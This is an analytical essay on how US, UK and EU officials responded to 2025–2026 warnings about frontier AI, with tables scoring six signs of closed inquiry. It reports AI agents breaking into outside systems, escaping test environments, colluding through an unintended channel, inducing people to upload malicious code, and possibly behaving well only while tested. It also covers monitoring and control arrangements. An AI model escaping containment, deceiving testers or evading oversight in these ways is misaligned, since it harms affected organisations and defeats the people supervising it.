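| June 2025 | | The Commerce Department drops "safety" from the name of its testing institute |
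| December 2025 | | Trump orders a campaign against state AI laws |
| April 2026 | The treasury secretary and the central bank's chair warn banks about a new AI model | |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump says he won't endanger America's lead over China | Trump cancels the signing of an AI order |
| 2 June 2026 | The White House denies that it is overseeing all new models | Trump signs an order for voluntary reviews |
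| August 2026 | An official confirms that the testing framework is final but gives no details | Members of Congress ask why the testing centre has stopped publishing |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls an AI takeover a "hoax" | |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump calls a safety accord "morally binding" | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 15 October 2026 | | A presidential task force commissions a report on AI risks |
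| 3 December 2026 | | The White House publishes dates for the companies to hire auditors |

### What the administration removed in 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. His administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test models with the companies' agreement. Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order.

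The administration repealed the reporting rule without finding another way to require companies to provide the information, so federal testers then saw only what the companies agreed to show them. The repeal alone would not show that the administration had stopped looking into the question, since it could think the rule badly designed and still want the reports.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with people who, he said, had used security as an excuse for regulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a White House plan that July called for research into controlling AI systems. The new name showed what the administration wanted to emphasise, but because the testing continued, it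 is weak evidence that the administration had closed itself to warnings.

The December 2025 executive order had more potential to reduce what the government knew. In it, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A president cannot repeal a state law, and companies had a fair complaint about following many different sets of rules. But some state laws also produce evidence. California's, signed three months before the order, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. No federal rule required this at the time.

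### Mythos and the June order

The tone changed in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks. The Federal Reserve is independent, so Powell did not speak for the president, but Bessent was a member of Trump's cabinet.

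The White House prepared an order on vetting such models and invited technology executives to see Trump sign it on 21 May. Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text and feared it might make America lose its lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version without a ceremony. It was not clear at the time how much the text had changed.

Under the June order, federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The same day, the White House described the order as a way for companies to share "cutting-edge cyber models"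 and said that overseeing every new model would harm free speech and innovation.

The order reopened only the part of the question that had frightened the banks, which was hacking ability. That ability also matters to the larger warning, because a system that escaped human control would probably need it. But a reviewer can measure how well a model hacks without learning whether it would deceive the people in charge of it. Thirty days is also a short time to find that out, because OpenAI learned of some of its own agents' misbehaviour only months after it happened.

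The order left the details to a testing framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this would not describe the framework's contents, so outsiders could not tell what the testers would look for or what would happen if they found it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had complained in June that the order was vague about which models would face scrutiny.

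### The "hoax" posts

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and asked the government to help with international coordination.

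Trump replied on 14 September in a series of social media posts. According to ABC News, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

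Trump's boast is hard to reconcile with his denial, since there would be nothing to stop if nothing bad could happen. A more charitable reading is that he rejected only the apocalyptic warnings and accepted that an AI company might need restraining. His government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But on that reading, the reassurance depends on the president's own judgement, which nobody can test in advance and which the country loses when he leaves office.

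David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, described the warnings as a manufactured panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that two days after Trump's posts, Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had drawn attention to the risks.

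Investigators could check parts of this theory, such as who paid for any campaign and whether Coxon had planned the resignation with others. But even if they found a carefully timed publicity effort with wealthy backers, the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months would be no less likely to come true.

The people who reassure the public have interests too. In a speakerphone call on 14 September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies buy, and the prospect of a slowdown had pushed shares down that morning.

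### The accord and the new name

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for *alignment*, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
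2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The first layer asks companies to watch for models that disobey them, which is remarkable after the "hoax" posts. Recent incidents had given reason for this request. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes. Trump signed a document that treats disobedient AI as a practical problem, whatever he thought about the end of humanity.

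The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Its text says that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged and gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, found that the order mentioned only one consultation, a poll of Trump's social media followers in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored the new name.

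Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for software that sorts post, but researchers already use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical AI at the centre of the extinction warnings. If an agency later reports that super intelligence is safe, readers will have to find out whether its experts studied the machines that Amodei fears or the software already used in offices.

### The task force

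On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first case came within days. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents or "inadequate corrective action".

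At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

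The study is the best evidence that the government has not closed the question. Besides cybersecurity and biological risks, it will cover "model control and accountability", which is close to the subject Trump had dismissed a month earlier. Its independence is less certain. Trump's January 2025 order creating the council made the president's science adviser and AI adviser, who was then Sacks, its co-chairs. If the finished study sets out disagreements among its authors, that would be a good sign that they were free to reach their own conclusions.

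The task force has also put dates on the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

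The auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired on December 31 would have 43 days before the task force's deadline, which is very little time to examine a company that trains frontier models. The task force may well settle its policy before it has any audit to consider.

### The testing centre

The government already had people who could test models without waiting for the companies' auditors. They worked at the former AI Safety Institute, which had been renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes it as tiny and leaderless. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent institute has also run the centre.

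The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. In late September OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 3,000 times the centre's annual budget. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress started asking why. Two former officials, who would not give their names, then told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) supports part of their account. It reports that a White House official told The Information in October that three senior people from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and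 to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but the centre publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot check whether its new bosses have altered its findings. American car-safety regulators, by contrast, crash-test vehicles and publish their analysis of the results, so anyone can see whether an official or manufacturer has misdescribed them.

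The White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the task force and the study from the science advisers.

### The administration's case

The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, powerful AI will still arrive, but a rival government will have the best systems. Someone who takes the danger seriously could accept this and conclude that the country most likely to handle AI carefully should develop it first. Altman answered that competitive pressure never justifies recklessness and that governments should coordinate.

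The argument is stronger against a pause than against testing. If America's lead were six months, a compulsory 30-day review would use up a sixth of it. The loss would not grow with each release, because developers could work on the next model during the review. Some people would still think that too much to give up. But studying existing models, or publishing the testers' findings, need not delay anything.

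Rules also carry risks that their supporters tend to overlook. A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes. Londoño thought that the June order, though mild, gave the head of the National Security Agency enough discretion to "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. People who distrust Trump ought to find this persuasive. Yet the government temporarily banned an Anthropic model without a general licensing law, so declining to write rules has left it able to block models without published criteria.

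Trump also asked, reasonably, when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. AI leaders may expect the rules to hurt someone else, such as the makers of open-source models that customers can run without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. That motive would be a reason to trust their warning less, but it would not show that the warning is wrong.

Finally, the administration prefers working arrangements to regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised this preference when the accord came out, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This approach has been quick. Trump obtained six signatures about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and the task force had dates from the companies about nine weeks later. Congress would probably have taken much longer, and might have passed a law about last year's models.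 The weakness is enforcement, because the administration had not said by November how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

These arguments make a respectable case for not regulating AI yet, and none of them depends on the danger being imaginary. Trump could have said in September that the risk was uncertain, that rules would help China and that his advisers would look into it. That would have been a decision that left the question of risk open, and it would have matched what his task force did a month later.

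### Scoring the six signs

| Sign | Score | Deciding fact | Best contrary fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance beyond the advice | Partly present | Trump dismissed "all other things bad" about AI after his own order had cited new security concerns | The advisers' study of model control did not exist yet, so he could not have overstated it |
| "No evidence" from a weak search | Absent | Trump's denial did not rely on any search or test | The government's search is so small that a clean result would mean little |
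| No arrangement for reopening | Partly present | Nobody has named a finding that would lead to binding rules | The task force has a deadline and has commissioned a study |
| The inquiry ended | Partly present | The testing centre stopped publishing and has no permanent head | The centre still exists, and the new study covers model control |
| The messengers discredited | Present | Trump and Sacks answered the warnings with talk of a conspiracy and a "psyop" | Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Amodei |
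| A judge dependent on those it judges | Present | The companies police themselves and hire their own auditors | Under the June order, federal agencies can test models themselves |

The first score could reasonably be higher. Bessent had warned bankers about an AI model in April, and the June order stated that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations". Trump's phrase "all other things bad" contradicts both if he meant it literally. But people write loosely on social media, and his main target was the idea of AI taking over. There is little on record from advisers on that subject, so the comparison that worked for BSE cannot be completed.

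Trump's hoax claim is not an example of the second sign because he did not say that anyone had looked for evidence, even though calling something a hoax is worse than saying there is no evidence for it. The sign could easily appear later if officials announce that a 30-day review found no danger.

The leaded petrol case suggested four things to look for when judging whether a government is prepared to reopen a decision. The US government has made somebody responsible for new evidence and has set a date. It has not specified what finding would change its policy, and it has given the testing centre little money. It therefore meets two of the four conditions, which is much better than the US Public Health Service did in 1926.

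"The inquiry ended" is the hardest sign to score. In Minamata, the government dissolved a committee and gave its question to people less able to answer it. In the United States, the testing centre has lost leaders and staff, but nobody has dissolved it, and the move to the White House might strengthen its work. The score depends on whether the centre is still testing, which outsiders cannot see. It would rise to "present" if testing had stopped, and fall to "absent" if testing were continuing but staff were forbidden to publish, although that secrecy would be a serious fault of its own.

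The White House's invitation to Amodei is weaker evidence against the fifth sign than it seems. It showed that Trump was willing to work with a critic, but neither Trump nor Sacks had answered what Amodei wrote about swarms of agents. The China argument does not address it either, because that argument is about how to respond to the danger rather than whether the danger is real.

The last sign applies to both the companies and the government's testers. Most of the evidence will come from the companies, whose internal controls are the first two layers of the accord. On the day Trump signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might catch that kind of failure, but under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The government's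 testers increasingly answer to the White House, and because Trump has called the danger a hoax, an employee who found strong evidence of it would have to contradict him.

Trump and Sacks account for the fifth sign and most of the first. The other signs come from how the government organises its testing, and would remain if both men stopped posting.

### Reversal, reopening or substitute?

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the June order as the administration belatedly redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". This is partly true, because the order partially reverses the administration's policy by asking companies to volunteer the kind of information that Biden's order had made them hand over. But Trump still called AI takeover a hoax three months after signing the order.

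"Partial reopening" fits the June order better. The government started looking again at one kind of danger, with the companies' permission and for a month at a time, and the White House took care to deny that it was doing more.

The September accord is a substitute for regulation, as Trump intended. It could also become a substitute for inquiry, depending on how people use it. Amodei and Sacks signed up to the same text, Amodei as an author of the promise and Sacks as its champion, but they drew different conclusions from it. If the accord is a start, someone in government will want to read the auditors' findings and ask what is missing. But if it means that the companies have accepted responsibility, the government has nothing left to find out.

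The October meeting somewhat supports the first of these views. It produced a deadline, a channel for reporting incidents, and a study that includes loss of control, all of which go further than the accord. The study is still being written, so it is too early to call this either closure or a full reopening.

By mid-February 2027 it should be easier to tell whether the administration is dismissing the warnings. A published study with a serious chapter on model control would count strongly in its favour, particularly if the testing centre had also started publishing again. If the deadline passes with only the accord in place, the companies' audits will have replaced the government's own investigation. Those audits could reassure people without reducing the danger, as Chisso's treatment plant at Minamata reassured people without removing the mercury.

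## Applying the signs to Britain and the European Union

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called fears that AI might threaten human life worldwide "exaggerated". In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". British officials published much of their advice and reasoning between those dates, so outsiders can follow how opinion changed. The European Union, by contrast, had by July 2025 listed loss of control among the risks that AI companies should assess, a year before the incidents that alarmed the British government.

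### The Lords committee's verdict

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, made recommendations that ministers were free to reject. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and set out to examine the next three years. It complained that the government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes AI safety, so in 2024 ministers were more worried about such risks than the committee was.

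The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought one unlikely within three years but would not rule it out. The committee was almost certain that no global threat to human life would appear within three years, and thought it "highly likely" that none would within ten. It wrote that worry about such a threat "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

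The ten-year judgement is less reassuring than it sounds. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, which would leave a 10% to 20% chance of an existential threat within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, alarmed MPs in September 2026 with an estimate of more than 10%. The committee may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense, in which case it is unclear how large a risk its members had accepted, or what figure they thought other people were exaggerating.

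Its main reason was that AI was already making existing crimes easier and cheaper. That is a good argument for spending money to fight fraud and cyberattacks, but it has no bearing on how likely the larger danger is. The committee also found that there were "no agreed warning indicators" for a catastrophe, and called this an intelligence blind spot. If nobody knows what the first signs of a catastrophe would look like, it is hard to be confident about something worse.

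The three-year forecast has held so far, but this is only weak evidence that it was right. Even if the risk were 10% a decade, spread evenly, there would be about a 97% chance of three years passing without harm.

To its credit, the committee told the government to keep monitoring the risk. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on a few firms' voluntary commitments. It therefore dismissed the extinction warning while asking for much of the work that could prove the dismissal wrong. But it did not set a date for reconsidering the warning or specify a finding that would lead it to do so.

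### From "safety" to "security"

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. After the change, the institute put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and less on bias and freedom of speech. It kept loss of control over AI within its remit, even though "security" usually suggests a human enemy.

Concern about losing control of AI persisted. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the institute that year, saying that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. In March 2026, Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that the institute was researching it.

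The institute's published results are better evidence than either letter. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were ahead of that trend. Officials who wanted to end the discussion would have had little reason to publish this.

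### The statement on runaway agents

Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the science and technology department and gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet for the first time, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 7 September the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). In one case hundreds of agents had communicated through an unintended channel for several days. Some agents had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

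The most reassuring claim in the statement was that good security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Narayan added that all the incidents had occurred during testing or development. Some developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and some models had reached the real internet while acting as if they were in a simulation.

Narayan also gave reasons for concern. He wrote that the organisations the agents broke into had met their own countries' security standards, and that if AI's abilities grew faster than the means of controlling it, the result could be a significant risk to public safety. Donald Thompson failed to give both sides in April 1989, when he told MPs only the comforting half of the advice on BSE.

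The reassurance does depend on a voluntary precaution. Comprehensive monitoring would probably have stopped the agents, but British law did not require it and the companies had not been doing it. An official who relies on good practice in this way should say who checks it. The offal ban had a similar weakness, since it protected people only where slaughterhouses followed it.

One of the incidents happened during the institute's own test, when an agent it had given internet access went further than staff intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. The government's tester had made the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests, but its public admission is a good sign, since Boeing and Chisso kept their worst test results to themselves.

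### Refusing a ban

The day after Narayan's statement, a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of artificial superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then asked Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement (Stan 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

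The refusal doesn't show that ministers had dismissed the danger, because someone can share all of Sobel's fears and still think a British ban would fail. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which could carry on elsewhere, although Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. Parliament would also have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it.

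The refusal was not closure, because ministers did not call superintelligence impossible or use the vote as a reason to stop the institute's research. Within three months Burnham had taken up the second half of the letter by seeking an international agreement, although his version would not prohibit anything.

### "Doomerism" in context

A short remark by Narayan on 1 October comes closer to one of the six signs. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) made the remark sound like a rejection of the warnings, but its summary gives a milder version, in which the minister wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

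Both words describe attitudes without answering any argument, so the remark was a poor reply to anyone with a specific warning. On its own it would count as discrediting the messengers, but Narayan had given reporters a reason three days earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, quotes him as saying that people must take it seriously when laboratory staff are very worried, and that testing was "clearly insufficient". He was more concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models exceeding their instructions. He thought that getting from those risks to extinction required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe".

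That is the sceptics' argument about the number of steps between today's incidents and a catastrophe, and he was entitled to make it. But he did not say which steps he doubted, so an outsider could not tell what evidence would change his mind. On 12 October, Narayan promised to take the warnings "extremely seriously" in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

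By 2 December Narayan seemed more worried. The headline of Lynch (2026), *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, is firmer than the article's first sentence, which says Narayan "suggested" that he was worried about the possibility. This was probably a shift in emphasis, since he had never called extinction impossible. He had just seen the institute's new advice to the prime minister.

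### What the institute told Burnham

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the four-page letter the next day. As with BSE, readers can therefore compare the advice with what Burnham did with it.

*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the main passages. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The institute's leaders believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They knew of "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

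The last two points guard against the mistake officials made with leaded petrol. The institute's leaders told the prime minister in advance that a lack of evidence would not be reassuring, because the evidence might arrive too late to use.

Burnham took the letter to the liaison committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read aloud two passages that both included the words "highly uncertain", according to a transcript by Byrne, one of the committee's MPs (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He said that he did not want to alarm anybody and that AI could bring great benefits, especially in health research. Very few ministers in the earlier cases presented their advice so fairly.

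The quotation that Downing Street wrote for the press was less careful. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning how unsure his advisers were. Elsewhere, the press release says only that the world "could be" approaching such a moment. Politics.co.uk put the tipping point in its headline.

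This is a mild case of the first sign in reverse, because "could" has become "is". The change matters because people may stop listening if the tipping point does not come. But a reader who doubted the quotation could check it against the letter the same afternoon. In 1990 nobody could check Acheson's assurance about beef against a published record of what the experts had told him that day.

Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigators were still examining. These attacks are a good reason to improve computer security. They add little to the evidence that AI might escape human control, because they show criminals using it successfully, but listeners could easily have confused the two risks.

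### Worry, money and law

A minister can be worried without paying for an inquiry or changing a rule. By early December the British government had paid for a fair amount of inquiry but had changed very few rules.

In September Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological risks from AI and one on responding when agents misbehave. The Budget then added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street gave a single total for all of these, so it is unclear how much will go towards finding out whether people can control more capable systems. Much of it may buy better defences against ordinary hackers.

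Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would have four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks;
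- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In Britain, companies still had no legal duty to do most of this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). More than two years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including no compulsory incident reporting, no power to halt a release and too little protection for whistleblowers. A government bill on cyber security will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty falls mainly on the organisations under attack.

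Ministers have never ruled out a law. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but left open the option of legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

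Each of these answers is reasonable on its own, but together they begin to look like a way to avoid making a decision. None included a date or described an incident that would make legislation necessary. The ministers' best defence is that a law written in 2024 might already be obsolete, and that most frontier developers are abroad. These are better arguments against detailed technical rules than against requiring companies to report incidents, which would be useful whatever the models could do.

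### Access by permission

The institute can test only the models that companies let it see. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September report in the Financial Times that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the institute had no legal power to demand access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe.

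Some people have moved from government to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role there and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The committee that vets such jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had been the driving force behind the 2023 AI safety summit.

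As with Ali Bahrami at the Federal Aviation Administration, careers like these are weak evidence about any particular decision. Even the direction of their influence is unclear. Anthropic sells AI and also warns about it, so people in London with ties to it might encourage alarm, or rules that suit the company, rather than complacency. Burnham said his own warning came partly from conversations with the laboratories. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before meeting the MPs.

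Parliament depends less on the companies, but it had some trouble reaching the institute. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions problems in keeping a model aligned with what people intend.

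A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It names four systemic risks they should always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that sign the code must describe in advance what level of risk they would accept, and review their safety framework at least once a year. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to every company that sells such a model in the EU.

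The AI Act has been slow to take effect. The code of practice appeared about ten weeks late. The duties on the most capable models began in August 2025, but the Act gave the European Commission no power to enforce them until a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Critics of the industry had some reason to see this as a retreat, but the proposal left loss of control on the list of risks, and someone worried mainly about extinction might not object to a delay in the rules on high-risk uses.

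In September 2026 the Commission joined calls for global AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown*). This shows that the Commission had not dismissed the warnings, but it is weaker evidence than the AI Act because it does not require anyone to look for risks. The call also serves the EU's interests, since its companies already face rules that foreign competitors may avoid.

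### The scores

| Sign | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance beyond the advice | Absent. Downing Street's quotation was more alarming than the advice | Absent. The code treats loss of control as a risk to assess |
| "No evidence" from a weak search | Absent. The institute warned that evidence might come too late | Absent. Developers must test for the risk |
| No arrangement for reopening | Partly present. Ministers have named no date or finding that would lead to a law | Absent. Companies must review their frameworks, and independent scientists can alert the Commission |
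| The inquiry ended | Absent. The institute still publishes, and testing has new money | Absent. The duty to investigate continues |
| The messengers discredited | Slight. "Doomerism" was a label, but Narayan also gave reasons | Absent |
| A judge dependent on those it judges | Present. Companies choose whether to give the institute access | Partly present. Companies do most of the testing, but the Commission can demand access |

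The European column looks better partly because it describes what the law requires. A company can file a thin assessment, and an understaffed regulator can accept it, without anyone breaking the Act. The Federal Aviation Administration had legal powers over Boeing that the British institute lacks, but still did not learn about the simulator test. The British scores are based more on what officials have done, such as publishing an unwelcome letter within a day.

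Britain's third score is the most debatable. A more generous judge might mark the sign absent, because the G20 presidency gives ministers a deadline of sorts. But that deadline is for an agreement that other countries may refuse. Until Parliament passes its own law, a company that withholds its next model from the institute will not break any British rule.

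## How to decide without closing the question

A government can be more definite about frontier AI than British ministers were in late 2026 and still keep an open mind. To do both, it has to say what it is doing now and arrange for someone to find out if it was wrong.

### Seven steps

A body that has to decide this month can guard against the six signs as follows.

1. Publish the experts' advice on the day of the decision, with its caveats and any dissents. The same applies to outside tests of AI models. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. They want testers to be free to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
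2. State what the search could have detected. For an AI model, this means how many tasks the testers set, how long they had, what the company let them see, and how often the model could have misbehaved without their noticing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasts.
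3. Name the findings that would reopen the question, and the people who must watch for them. The findings should be things that could happen before a disaster, and the watchers need enough access to notice them. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could have discovered or verified the break-ins that those companies disclosed in 2026.
4. Fund the follow-up before announcing the decision, for long enough that the investigators do not have to please anyone to keep their jobs.
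5. Separate the people who assess the hazard from the people who promote the technology. They need different bosses and different budgets.
6. Protect those who report problems. Employees need protection from dismissal, while outside testers need it from lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report.
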